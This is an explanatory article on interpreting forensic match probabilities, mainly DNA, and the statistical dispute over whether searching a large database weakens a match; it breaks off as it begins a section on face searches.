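# How AI systems should report the strength of a match found by searching a large database

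## What does a match tell you, and what does it leave out?

Forensic identification is the attempt to work out the source of a trace or image, meaning the person who left the trace, such as a bloodstain, or who appears in the image. An examiner or a computer compares the trace or image with a known person and reports whether the two match. A match narrows the group of people who could be the source. More than one person may remain in that group, so laboratories attach a probability to the match. Expert witnesses, lawyers and judges have misread that probability so often that the most common mistakes have names.

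Computers can now compare one trace with the records of millions of people. According to Balding's course notes, *Evaluating DNA evidence* (2016), Britain's national DNA database held the profiles of over 5 million people in March 2016, and routine searches of it produced 29,315 matches between a person and a crime scene in a single year. Police also search collections of face images, and an AI assistant may report the result of either kind of search to a detective or a member of the public. Wording that report well takes some elementary probability, which is easiest to see with DNA.

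### One in a million

Suppose a burglar cuts a hand on a broken window and leaves blood behind. Police give a laboratory one man's name and a sample from him. The analyst reports that his DNA profile matches the blood and that the profile is "one in a million". What can a listener conclude?

The figure is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person who is not the source would match anyway. It applies to a comparison with one person. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) illustrates the difference between one person and many with a lottery, in which a person named in advance has a tiny chance of winning although somebody may well win. Similarly, a stranger picked at random would almost certainly not match the blood, but the chance that at least one of ten million strangers matches is above 99.99%.

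The listener wants to know the chance that this man is the source. The random match probability isn't enough to work that out, because the chance also depends on how many other people could have left the blood. Suppose ten million people could have, including this man, and nothing singled him out before the test. One of the ten million is the source and is certain to match. Each of the other 9,999,999 has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so about ten of them would match too.

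| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | about 10 | about 9,999,989 | 9,999,999 |
| Total | about 11 | about 9,999,989 | 10,000,000 |

The man belongs to a group of about eleven people who match, and nothing yet distinguishes him from the other ten. The chance that the blood came from him is therefore about 1 in 11, or 9%.

Ten is only an average. There might be six innocent people who match, or fourteen, and nobody has tested them. Slooten and Meester (2017) prove in *Forensic identification* that the average is still the right number to use. If there are *N* other people and each matches independently with probability *p*, the chance that the person who matched is the source is exactly 1/(1 + *Np*). Statisticians call this the island problem. In Balding's version, there are 101 islanders, the culprit has a trait that one person in 100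 has, and a suspect has it too. On average, one of the other 100 islanders also has it, so the chance that the suspect is guilty is a half.

### Prior odds, likelihood ratio, posterior odds

Counting heads works when everyone starts out equally likely to be the source. A more general method uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 1/6 becomes odds of 1 to 5. The method is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

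*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone takes the match into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. With *S* for "this man is the source" and *M* for "he matches", and with a vertical bar for "given that", the rule reads:

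P(*S* | *M*) / P(not *S* | *M*) = [P(*S*) / P(not *S*)] × [P(*M* | *S*) / P(*M* | not *S*)]

In the burglary, the prior odds that the man is the source are about 1 to 10 million. The likelihood ratio is the probability that he would match if he were the source, which is 1, divided by the probability that he would match if he were not, which is one in a million. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, as before. For a simple DNA match, the likelihood ratio is always 1/*p*, according to a National Academies teaching module on the American case of Troy Brown, so a rarer profile is stronger evidence.

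The prior odds often start from a base rate, which is how common the thing in question is before considering evidence about the particular case. In the module's medical example, a blood test for prostate cancer is positive in about 70% of men who have the cancer and 10% of men who do not, a likelihood ratio of 7. If one in eleven men of the patient's age has the cancer, a positive result turns prior odds of 1 to 10 into posterior odds of 7 to 10, or a probability of 41%. Doctors can take their base rate from a survey of patients, but a court has no such survey. Balding calls the corresponding probability in a criminal case a difficult quantity because it depends on all the other evidence.

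### The prosecutor's fallacy

The best-known mistake is to treat the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, though defence lawyers and expert witnesses commit it too. It takes two forms, depending on which number the expert reported.

| Number reported | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | If this man is not the source, the chance that he would match is one in a million. | Given the match, the chance that this man is not the source is one in a million. |
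| Likelihood ratio | The match is a million times more probable if this man is the source than if he is not. | Given the match, this man is a million times more likely to be the source than not. |

The sentences in each row use nearly the same words, but the correct ones give the probability of the match, assuming something about the man, while the incorrect ones give the probability of something about the man, assuming the match. Balding compares this mistake to reasoning from "cows have four legs" to "whatever has four legs is a cow". In the burglary, the right figure for the first incorrect sentence is 91%, not one in a million.

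A single question from a barrister can lead an expert to confuse the chance of finding the evidence with the chance that it came from someone else. The Royal Statistical Society's guide describes the English trial of Alan Doheny for rape, where an expert put the chance of finding the combination of DNA and blood groups at about 1 in 40 million. The prosecution then asked for the likelihood of its being anybody other than Doheny, and the expert answered, "Is about 1 in 40 million." The Court of Appeal allowed Doheny's appeal.

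Many forensic scientists now report likelihood ratios, partly to keep experts from stating who the source is. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, shows that this does not prevent the fallacy. A listener who hears "a million times more probable" and takes it for the posterior odds has in effect set the prior odds at 1 to 1, as though the man had been as likely as not to be the source before anyone tested him. The same mistake is possible when the ratio is put into words. Under a European scale that Cuellar cites, a likelihood ratio of 5,000 counts as "strong" support, but in the burglary example, with ten million people, it would leave odds of 1 to 2,000 that the man is the source.

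In Cuellar's example, police investigating a murder found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's yard, of the same kind as one missing from the victim's jacket. The state had about 5 million tabs of that kind and, by Cuellar's admitted guess, 500 million of other kinds. The likelihood ratio is then 101, but the posterior odds that the tab came from the victim's jacket are only about 1 to 5 million. Those odds deserve some suspicion because they assume that every pull tab in the state was equally likely to end up in that yard. Any evidence connecting the defendant with the victim would raise them a great deal.

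How much harm the fallacy does depends on the prior odds. At Troy Brown's trial in Nevada, the analyst testified that one person in 3 million shared the profile from the crime. Although she said she preferred that figure, the prosecutor led her to accept that the likelihood that the source was not Brown was 0.000033%. The National Academies module calculates the result for three different prior odds. If the rest of the evidence had made Brown as likely as not to be the source, the posterior odds would be 3 million to 1, and the prosecutor's figure would be right. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would still leave 3,000 to 1 in favour. But if Brown had been one of ten million equally likely men, the probability that he was the source would be only 23% given the same match.

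Someone who commits this fallacy can still reach a true conclusion. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* describes the case of Andrew Deen, whose rape conviction the Court of Appeal quashed because the DNA expert, and then the judge, had misinterpreted a figure of 1 in 3 million in this way. He was convicted again at a retrial without the error.

The same mistake occurs in recent cases that don't involve DNA. *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, by Mackor and Prakken, describes a recent Dutch prosecution of a couple who had been in 56 car-park collisions in 74 months. The trial court convicted them of insurance fraud, relying in part on an insurers' study from another case, which argued that so many collisions would be extremely improbable by chance and must therefore have another cause. But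 hardly anyone stages dozens of collisions either, so what matters is which of the two explanations is less rare. Mackor and Prakken do not claim that the couple were innocent, since witnesses had described the same method each time.

### The opposite mistake

The match in the burglary case is strong evidence against the defendant, even though about ten other people match the blood just as well. Before the test he was one of ten million possible sources, and after it he is one of about eleven. The match multiplied the odds that he is the source by a million, and it falls short of proof only because those odds started so low. A defence lawyer might argue that the match proves nothing because other people match too, but that would ignore most of the evidence.

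The Royal Statistical Society's guide illustrates the defence fallacy with a partial DNA profile that occurs in one person in 10,000 and a pool of 100,000 possible sources. A defence lawyer argues that about ten people would match, so the defendant has a 10% chance of being the source. That figure is correct if all 100,000 people were equally likely to be the source before the DNA evidence was considered. They almost never are, because they differ in age, motive, alibi and much else. The lawyer's mistake is using the 10% to override that other evidence instead of combining the two.

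The same caution applies to the 9% in the burglary. Slooten and Meester doubt that a court could accept a calculation that treats every member of a population as equally likely to be the criminal. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it fits a real case only when there is no other information to use.

### How other evidence changes the answer

Living near the burgled house is ordinary evidence, and nobody would convict on it alone. Some burglars do work within walking distance of home, so suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 of the ten million people live that close and that each of them is 1,000 times as likely to be the burglar as anyone who lives farther away. If the man who matched lives nearby, his prior odds are about 1 to 20,000, and the match's likelihood ratio of a million raises them to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If he lives far away, his prior odds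 are about 1 to 20 million, and the same match raises his probability to only 5%.

Balding's general formula does this for any number of people and any mixture of evidence. It gives each alternative person *X* a weight *w*, which is how likely *X* is to be the culprit relative to the suspect, based on all the evidence except the match. A weight of 1 means *X* is as likely as the suspect, and a weight of 1/1,000 means *X* is a thousandth as likely. The probability that the suspect is the source is then 1/(1 + *p* × the sum of all the weights). When every weight is 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + *Np*).

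Judges have also reasoned, without algebra, that what a match shows about guilt depends on the other evidence. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), Lord Justice Phillips imagined a profile shared by only 26 men in the United Kingdom. If the defendant had a convincing alibi at the other end of England, it would seem highly improbable that he was responsible, despite the match. If he had been near the scene, it would "seem almost incredible" that another of the 26 had been there too. Under the court's model direction, the judge tells jurors that perhaps four or five men could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether he left it.

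This explains a division of labour that Balding and Cuellar both recommend. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, which rests on genetics and laboratory work, while the juror supplies the prior odds, which rest on alibis, witnesses and maps, where a geneticist has no special authority. The arrangement is sound in principle, but it gives a listener with no statistical training one of the two numbers and leaves them to work out the other unaided. Mackor and Prakken think experts can sometimes help with the prior odds too, when there are data on those odds.

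### Brothers and laboratory mistakes

The random match probability assumes that the people being compared are unrelated and that the laboratory made no mistake. If either assumption is false, the figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

Brothers share much of their DNA, so a brother is far more likely to match than an unrelated man. Balding considers a case with a defendant, his untested brother and 100 unrelated men, all equally suspect before the DNA test. Each unrelated man has a one in a million chance of matching, and the brother has a one in 100 chance. The probability that the defendant is the source is then about 99%. Leaving out the brother would raise it to 99.99%, making the chance of innocence look a hundred times smaller than it is. Troy Brown had four brothers. The figure given at his trial for the chance that each brother would share his profile was 1 in 6,500, while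 a later expert report on his behalf put the chance that at least one of the four would match at 1 in 66. The Supreme Court still considered the DNA evidence powerful.

Mistakes matter even more when the profile is very rare. A mislabelled tube or a contaminated sample can produce a match between two people whose DNA differs. If that happened in, say, one of every 10,000 comparisons, an innocent person would match at least that often, and the likelihood ratio could not rise much above 10,000 however rare the profile. In the burglary, the posterior odds would then be about 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10. Balding concludes that once such an error is much more likely than a coincidence, the chance of a coincidence hardly affects the weight of the evidence. Error rates are also harder to measure than profile frequencies, which may be why they get less attention in court.

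### Being the source is not being guilty

A match probability concerns only who left the blood, not whether that person committed the crime. In *Regina v Grant* (2008), the only evidence against the defendant in a robbery case was DNA on a balaclava left at the scene, with a match probability of one in a billion. The experts could not say how the DNA had got there, and somebody else might have brought the balaclava. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal.

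Drystone Chambers' *R v Tsekiri Jonathan* (2026) summarises another English case with the same one-in-a-billion figure. A man had left semen on a woman's clothing during an indecent assault, and more than ten years later a suspect's profile matched it. Nobody doubted that whoever left the semen was the attacker, so the match alone was enough to give the defendant a case to answer. The statistics were the same in both cases, but the step from the source of the DNA to the offender was different. Jackson and Biedermann (2019), in *"Source" or "activity"*, warn that a sound match probability can mislead badly when the dispute is about how the DNA came to be where it was.

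### One comparison or millions

Balding describes two assaults. In the first, the victim recognises the attacker and gives the police his name. The suspect has injuries that fit the allegation and no convincing alibi, and when the laboratory tests him, his DNA matches the DNA from the crime. In the second, the victim can say nothing useful about the attacker, so the police compare the DNA from the crime with stored profiles one by one until they find a man who matches. He lives in another part of the country, has a good alibi, and has no other known link to the crime.

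In the first case, a one-to-one comparison, investigators already have a person in mind and check that person against the trace. In the second, a one-to-many search, the computer compares the trace with everyone in a search pool, also called a database or, in face recognition, a gallery. When a match from such a search first makes someone a suspect, it is called a database hit, or cold hit. The burglary example was a one-to-one comparison, although for simplicity it included as little other evidence against the man as there is in most cold hits.

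The random match probability could be identical in Balding's two assaults, yet the first case looks overwhelming and the second does not, partly because the prior odds are so different. The remaining question is whether the search itself changes the weight of the match. The National Academies module includes this question as an exercise: if Troy Brown had been found by searching a database with 3 million other people in it, would the likelihood ratio still be 3 million? A search that size creates 3 million opportunities for a coincidental match, but it also rules out almost everyone in the database.

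## Does searching a large database make a match weaker evidence?

A search makes a match very slightly stronger evidence against the person it finds, because it also clears everyone else in the database. The case as a whole is still usually weaker than one where the police already had a suspect, because a database match often comes with no other evidence. Statisticians argued about these points from 1992 until about 2007, and for much of that time the official American advice was that a search weakens the match itself.

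### Two American reports

The advice came from the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that advised the government on science. Two of its committees reported on DNA evidence, one in 1992 and the other in 1996. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, explain both committees' reasoning and reject it.

The 1992 committee reasoned that searching a database makes a coincidental match more likely than comparing a trace with one suspect, because the laboratory tests thousands of hypotheses instead of one. If one person in 10,000 has a certain profile, there is about a 10% chance of finding it by coincidence in a database of 1,000 people. The committee therefore wanted investigators to treat a hit only as grounds for taking a new sample from the person and testing it at additional loci, which are places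 on the genome that the first test did not measure. The jury would hear the figure for the new loci but would not be told about the database match.

If the expert reports only the results at new loci, the size of the search cannot have influenced them, because nobody picked the suspect for those results. But this discards a great deal of evidence. In Donnelly and Friedman's example, a search of 100,000 profiles produces one match, with a random match probability of 1 in 10 million. A second test at independent loci also matches, with a probability of 1 in a million. The probability that an unrelated person would match on both tests is 1 in 10 trillion, yet the expert could tell the jury only about the 1 in a million.

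Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, added the practical objection that a small or degraded trace may not contain enough DNA for a second test, so a prosecution might never start despite strong evidence. They also pointed out that police find suspects by searching fingerprints and photographs, and courts do not usually keep those matches from the jury.

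The 1996 committee agreed that its predecessor's rule would be hard to follow. It let the jury hear about the original match but still held that a search makes the match weaker evidence. Its chapter on statistics, the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, compares a search to tossing coins. Twenty fair coins all land heads about once in a million attempts, so seeing this on the first attempt is reason to think the coins are biased. Someone who makes millions of attempts should expect to see it eventually, so it would not be evidence of bias.

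On this view, the expert should ask how likely it is that at least one person in the pool would match if the source were not in it. That probability is at most *Np*, where *N* is the number of people in the pool and *p* is the random match probability. The committee recommended multiplying *p* by *N*, so a one-in-a-million profile found in a pool of 1,000 people would be reported as "1 in 1,000".

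The adjustment is drastic for larger pools. Police found John Puckett, the defendant in a California murder case, by searching 338,000 profiles. *False positives*, a post on the blog Probably?, calculates that the rule changes the figure in his case from 1 in 1.1 million to about 1 in 3.

### Two questions about the same search

Suppose the burglary again has ten million possible sources and a one-in-a-million profile, but this time the police have no suspect. They compare the blood with a database of one million of the ten million people, and exactly one man matches. Let *n* be the size of the whole population, so *n* is ten million and *N* is one million, and suppose again that everyone was equally likely to be the source beforehand.

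One question is whether this man is the source. The evidence is that he matches and that the other *N* − 1 people in the pool do not. If he is the source, he is certain to match, and the probability that none of the others does is (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). If he is not the source, then the source is one of *n* − 1 other people, and there are two possibilities:

- The source is one of the *N* − 1 other people in the pool. The evidence could not then have arisen, because that person would have matched.
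- The source is one of the *n* − *N* people outside the pool. The man must then have matched by coincidence, with probability *p*, while the others in the pool again failed to match.

The probability of the evidence if he is not the source is therefore the chance that the source is outside the pool, (*n* − *N*)/(*n* − 1), multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The factor (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) cancels, which leaves:

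*likelihood ratio for "this man is the source"* = (*n* − 1) / (*p*(*n* − *N*))

For the burglary, this comes to about 1.11 million. With only one suspect, *N* = 1 and the formula reduces to 1/*p*, or one million. By this measure, searching the pool made the match about 11% stronger.

A different question is whether the source is anywhere in the pool. The evidence is now only that exactly one person in the pool matched, whoever that was. If the source is in the pool, this happens when nobody else matches, which again has probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). If the source is outside, any one of the *N* people could be the single coincidental match, so the probability is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Dividing gives:

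*likelihood ratio for "the source is in the pool"* = 1 / (*Np*)

In the burglary this is exactly 1. A search of a million people would produce exactly one match about 37% of the time whether or not the source were among them, so a single match is no evidence about whether the pool contains the source.

Slooten and Meester give both formulas and call them well known. The formulas agree once you multiply each by its own prior odds, although they look irreconcilable before that. The prior odds that this man was the source were 1 to 9,999,999, and the prior odds that the source was in a pool holding a tenth of the population were 1 to 9.

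| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this man the source? | 1 to 9,999,999 | about 1.11 million | 1 to 9 |
| Is the source in the pool? | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 to 9 |

Either way, the chance that the man is the source is 10%. The posterior odds must be the same because, once everyone else in the pool has failed to match, "the source is in the pool" and "this man is the source" are equivalent.

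When the police tested only one man, he was one of about eleven people expected to match, so there was a 9% chance that he was the source. The search has now tested 999,999 of the others and found no match among them. About nine of the nine million people still untested would match, so he is one of about ten.

### When the pool includes everyone

The two ratios move in opposite directions as the pool grows. In the table, the population is fixed at ten million and every search is assumed to produce exactly one match.

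| People in the pool | Ratio for "this man is the source" | Ratio for "the source is in the pool" | Chance that he is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 9% |
| 1 million | 1.11 million | 1 | 10% |
| 5 million | 2 million | 0.2 | 17% |
| 9 million | 10 million | 0.11 | 50% |
| 9,999,999 | 10 trillion | 0.1 | 99.9999% |

About nine people in a pool of nine million would match by coincidence, so finding only one match would be rare, and informative when it happens. If the pool holds all ten million people, the source must be in it, so the one man who matched must be the source.

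Balding and Donnelly challenged the argument for multiplying with an extreme case of this kind, an error-free database of every person on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, that person is the source. But if a match lost value as it became easier to find, this one would be worthless, because a search of everyone is certain to produce a match.

The 1996 committee acknowledged that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer and that the analysis must allow for a database covering much of the population, but its recommendation to multiply includes no such allowance. Donnelly and Friedman object that none is possible without undermining the argument for multiplying, because *Np* always rises as the pool grows. Defenders of the rule could correctly answer that the prior odds that the source is in the pool rise too, which is why the posterior odds are correct. But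 an expert who follows the rule reports only the likelihood ratio, which keeps falling as the pool grows even though the proof gets stronger.

Donnelly and Friedman found a stranger consequence in pools larger than 1/*p*. Suppose the burglary pool held two million people. The ratio for the pool would be 0.5, and the man who matched could claim that the evidence counted in his favour. The search result does make it less likely that the source is in the pool. If the source were there, we would expect about three matches, his own and two coincidences, but the search found only one. The chance that the pool contains the source therefore falls from 20% to 11%. However, the search also ruled out everyone else in the pool, so the man who matched now has an 11% chance of being the source, up from one in ten million before the search.

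### A pool is not on trial

Anders Stockmarr, a biostatistician in Copenhagen, knew about the problem of very large databases and still thought the ratio for the pool was correct. His 1999 article in *Biometrics* gave the 1996 advice a more careful foundation. *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) summarises his main objection to the larger ratio, which was that the hypothesis "this man is the source" comes from the data. Nobody had a reason to single him out before the search, and it looks circular to use the same search both to choose the hypothesis and to support it. The police could have written down the hypothesis "the source is in the pool" in advance, and after a single match the two hypotheses are equivalent.

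The FBI's advisers on DNA found this persuasive. The DNA Advisory Board's *Statistical and Population Genetics Issues Affecting the Evaluation of the Frequency* (2000) describes a murder in which the only evidence is a DNA profile from a cigarette butt. The profile has a random match probability of 1 in 100,000, and a search of 100,000 people produces one match. Under Balding and Donnelly's approach, investigators would hear that the evidence is 100,000 times more likely if the man is the source than if he is not. This seems far too strong, since a search of that size would often find someone by chance. The ratio for the pool is 1, which seems much closer to the truth.

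The Board was right that the case against the man is weak. If ten million people could have smoked the cigarette, about 99 of those outside the database would also match, so the man's chance of being the source is about 1%. But the match raised that chance from one in ten million, and a likelihood ratio is supposed to measure how much the evidence changes the odds. The Board accepted that both approaches were mathematically correct. It preferred the smaller number because American criminal courts had not considered Bayesian reasoning about DNA, and because people who hear the larger number without prior odds can easily misread it to the suspect's disadvantage. The risk of misreading is a reasonable concern, but it does not show that the match is weak evidence.

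The usual reply to Stockmarr is that a court tries one person. Balding and Donnelly write that the people in the database "are not collectively on trial", so the chance that somebody in it would match is irrelevant. Donnelly and Friedman answer the charge of circularity by noting that the man was a possible source before the search, like everybody else who had not been ruled out. Anyone could have written down ten million hypotheses in advance, one for each person, and given each the same tiny probability. The search drew attention to a hypothesis that already existed, and its low prior probability already reflects the lack of any earlier reason to suspect him.

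Storvik and Egeland also summarise a related point that Philip Dawid made in a 2001 comment on Stockmarr's article. The two hypotheses are equivalent only after the search. They had very different probabilities before it, so it makes no sense to use the likelihood ratio for one to measure the evidence for the other. Stockmarr's number is correct when combined with the prior odds for the pool, but a juror has no reason to think about those odds.

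### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Suppose a witness makes a shaky identification of a man, the police test him, and his DNA matches. In another case, a database search finds the man first, and the police later discover the same shaky witness. Balding and Donnelly argue that the two juries have the same information, except that the second jury also knows some other people have been ruled out. If that knowledge matters, it should count against the defendant. Dividing the strength of the match by the size of the database would make the second case look far weaker.

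The number of comparisons is no better a guide to the strength of the evidence. If police already have a matching suspect and check the database as a precaution, finding no other match should reassure them. If every comparison weakened the evidence, this result would instead damage the prosecution, and the defence could weaken the case further by having more databases searched. Donnelly and Friedman also consider police who pick one profile from the database at random and find that it matches. They made only one comparison, so multiplying by the number of comparisons changes nothing. But their evidence is slightly weaker than if they had searched the whole database and found only the same man, because they have ruled out nobody else.

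Many ordinary investigations are also searches. Detectives test the most likely suspect, then the next most likely, and so on until someone matches. In a serious case, they might be almost certain to keep testing until they found a match. If a match were weaker evidence the more likely the procedure was to produce one, it would be nearly worthless for the crimes the police worked hardest to solve.

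The order in which evidence is found can matter in one respect, by affecting how reliable the non-DNA evidence is. A detective who already has a database hit may lead a witness towards the man who matched, or read too much into an ambiguous fact. Donnelly and Friedman accept that identifications made after a hit may deserve less trust for this reason. They think defence lawyers can explain the danger to a jury without any change to the DNA figure.

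### The analogy with multiple testing

The coin-tossing argument is based on a sound rule in science. A researcher who tests a hundred useless drugs, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, should expect about five of them to appear to work. Researchers therefore usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run many. On this argument, a database search needs the same precaution because it also makes many comparisons.

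In the drug trials, every drug could be useless, and one drug's failure is little evidence about whether the next one works. In the burglary, exactly one person left the blood, so ruling out each person who doesn't match makes everyone else a little more likely to be the source. Balding uses this to argue that multiple testing is not a problem here. Donnelly and Friedman replace the committee's coins with a piggy bank that contains one biased coin. A tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin twenty times. One lands heads every time, and the others land heads about half the time. The other coins' results make it slightly more likely that the coin that always landed heads is the biased one.

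In a 2007 report in *Biometrics*, Storvik and Egeland took the worry about false positives more seriously. They asked how often a search would lead to the wrong person, and showed that the answer depends on which searches one counts. If 1,000 burglaries like this one were each followed by a search of a million people, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Result of the search | Number of searches |
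|---|---|
| Exactly one match, with the source | 37 |
| Exactly one match, with someone else | 331 |
| No match, or more than one | 632 |

If the police prosecute whenever there is exactly one match, they prosecute the wrong man in 331 of the 1,000 burglaries, or 33%. When *Np* is small, this rate is close to *Np*, the number that the 1996 committee recommended. But a court never sees the 632 cases in which nobody was prosecuted. Of the 368 defendants who appear in court, 331 (90%) are not the source. This agrees with the 10% chance that Bayes' rule gives that the man in the burglary is the source.

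Storvik and Egeland's calculation needs an assumption about how likely the source is to be in the pool, so, as they admit, it does not avoid prior probabilities. But it shows that someone who cares mainly about error rates can reach the same answer as someone who uses Bayes' rule. They concluded that 1/(*Np*) should not be used to measure the evidence, and by then most specialists agreed. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, had already noted that many statisticians in the field disagreed with Stockmarr and the 1996 committee.

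### Why Meester and Sjerps prefer posterior odds

Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps thought the trouble was with the likelihood ratio itself. Their 2003 paper, *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem*, approaches the dispute through the two-stain problem, a similar puzzle that involves no database.

In a simple version of the puzzle, two people commit a burglary and each leaves a bloodstain. A suspect matches the stain on the window, which has a profile shared by one person in a million. The likelihood ratio is about a million for the hypothesis that he left that stain, but only about half a million for the hypothesis that he was one of the two burglars, because a burglar had an even chance of having left the other stain instead. With ten million possible burglars, the prior odds that he was one of the two are twice the prior odds that he left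 the stain on the window, so both calculations give posterior odds of about 1 to 10.

The same evidence can have several likelihood ratios, depending on how the hypotheses are worded, and the question of which one is the true strength of the evidence may have no answer. The posterior odds stay the same across wordings, provided that the hypotheses are equivalent given the evidence. Meester and Sjerps therefore recommend focusing on the posterior odds. This would settle the dispute between Stockmarr on one side and Balding and Donnelly on the other, since both sides agree on those odds.

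This is mathematically convincing but awkward in court, because posterior odds require prior odds, which are normally for the jury to decide. Slooten and Meester point out that the expert's own number may also depend on prior odds. The figure of 1.11 million, for example, depends on the assumption that the pool had a 10% chance of containing the source.

Their analysis also suggests that the expert can avoid this difficulty by comparing "this man is the source" with "someone outside the pool is the source". The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1/*p*, whatever the prior odds. In the burglary, the prior odds are 1 to 9 million, and multiplying them by a million gives 1 to 9 again. Balding and Donnelly had reached a similar practical conclusion by a different argument. They thought it convenient to report the same figure as for a single suspect, because the true figure is only slightly larger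 and the difference favours the defendant.

### Two ways to get the answer wrong

A detective who hears that a man matches a one-in-a-million DNA profile may react as though the police had suspected him before the match. That is a mistake because it ignores the tiny prior odds. In the burglary, it means treating a 10% chance as near certainty.

Ruling out other people in the database does little to make up for the missing evidence. Donnelly and Friedman calculate when a match from testing a single suspect leaves a stronger case than a database hit. In the burglary, the suspect needs to be, before the DNA test, only about 1.11 times as likely as anyone else to be the source. Almost any real ground for suspicion would raise his likelihood by more than that.

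Sometimes the other evidence points away from the suspect. Donnelly and Friedman's textbook example is *Regina v Adams* (1998), an English rape case separate from the Adams appeal heard with Doheny's. Adams lived and worked in the general area of the attack, and his DNA matched. But the victim did not pick him out of a line-up and said he looked about twenty years older than her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A jury had to weigh this conflicting evidence against the match, however strong the match was.

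The opposite error is to discount the match twice. Suppose an expert follows the 1996 advice and tells the jury that, after allowing for the search, the likelihood ratio is 1. Because nothing else connects the man with the burglary, a careful juror starts from odds of 1 to 10 million. Multiplying by 1 leaves those odds unchanged, as though the DNA had never matched. The correct odds are 1 to 9, so the juror has underestimated them by a factor of more than a million.

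The expert's ratio of 1 is about the pool, so it gives the right answer only when combined with the pool's prior odds of 1 to 9. The juror has instead combined it with the prior odds for one man, though each step seems prudent on its own. Donnelly and Friedman think jurors would usually do this, because they naturally ask whether the defendant left the trace and have no reason to ask whether somebody in the database did. This is their main stated reason for thinking the dispute matters in practice, even though both sides agree on the posterior odds.

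Mixing the numbers the other way is just as bad. If someone takes the 10% chance that the database contained the source, which is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplies those odds by the 1.11 million that applies to the man, they will wrongly conclude that the odds are about 123,000 to 1 that he is the source.

The 1992 advice can cause a similar loss. After the hit in the burglary, the odds are 1 to 9. If a second test at new loci also matches, with another one-in-a-million probability, the odds rise to about 111,000 to 1. A juror who starts from 1 to 10 million and hears only about the second test reaches only 1 to 10.

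### What the simple model leaves out

So far we have assumed that everyone was equally likely to be the source before the search. But many DNA databases hold people who have been arrested or convicted, and they may be more likely than average to be the source. Donnelly and Friedman allow for this with a multiplier, *m*, which is how many times more likely each person in the database is to be the source than each person outside it. The posterior odds become *m*/(*p*(*n* − *N*)). If *m* were 10 in the burglary, the man's chance of being the source would rise from 10% to 53%, a far larger effect than any due to the search. Whether a jury may draw inferences from a defendant's presence in a police database is a delicate legal question.

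Unequal prior odds also explain how a bigger database can produce less reliable matches. Slooten and Meester consider the long-run share of single matches that are with the true source. The ratio 1/(*Np*) is the right one for calculating that share, which describes the database's record and not the case against one defendant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database of a million people has a 30% chance of containing the source of a one-in-a-million profile. A single match is then correct 30% of the time. If the authorities add another million people who rarely commit crimes, the chance that the database contains the source might rise only to 35%, while the expected number of coincidental matches doubles. The share of single matches that are correct then falls to 21%.

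The 21% average combines two groups with different chances. A single match with one of the original million now has a 32% chance of being correct, slightly more than before, because the search has ruled out more people. A single match with one of the newcomers has only a 7% chance. When we know which group the matched person belongs to, it would be a mistake to give him the average.

A search can also return several people who match, and at most one of them can be the source. If two men in the burglary pool match and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 11 chance of being the source, because about nine untested people would also match. If other evidence had already made one of the two men ten times as likely as anyone else to be the source, his chance would be about 50% and the other man's about 5%. Searches that return graded scores, such as face searches, need a more general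 method.

The model also leaves out relatives. In the burglary example, an untested brother with a 1 in 100 chance of matching hardly changes the result, because about nine strangers would match anyway. With a much rarer profile, there may be no matching strangers, and the brother can become the most plausible alternative to the person the search found. The DNA Advisory Board recommended sampling any relative there was reason to suspect.

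The old dispute has resurfaced over some police forces' deliberate searches of databases for relatives of an unknown source. Slooten and Meester report that an American committee recommended dividing the likelihood ratio for kinship by the size of the database before deciding whether to pursue a lead. They reply that the result is not the likelihood ratio in favour of a relationship.

Laboratory error makes the whole-earth example less certain. Even if everyone is in the database, a mistake in the true source's stored profile could cause the search to miss him, and a single match could then be with someone else. Balding and Donnelly show that such errors reduce the benefit of ruling people out. The search still strengthens the match as long as a source in the pool is more likely to match than other people are.

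A mistake can also produce a false match. Donnelly and Friedman stress that what matters is the chance of such a mistake in the particular case, not the laboratory's overall error rate. They expect that chance to be lower after a database search than in many cases with an existing suspect, because the laboratory will have profiled the matched man long before the crime sample, and often in a different building. This leaves fewer opportunities to mix up the two samples.

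## Why can a face search give a high score to the wrong person?

A face search ranks everyone in the database by how closely they resemble the person in the image. Unlike a DNA search, which can return no match, it always puts somebody first, even if the person in the image is not in the database. In a database of millions, whoever comes first will often look very much like the person in the image.

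### From photograph to ranked list

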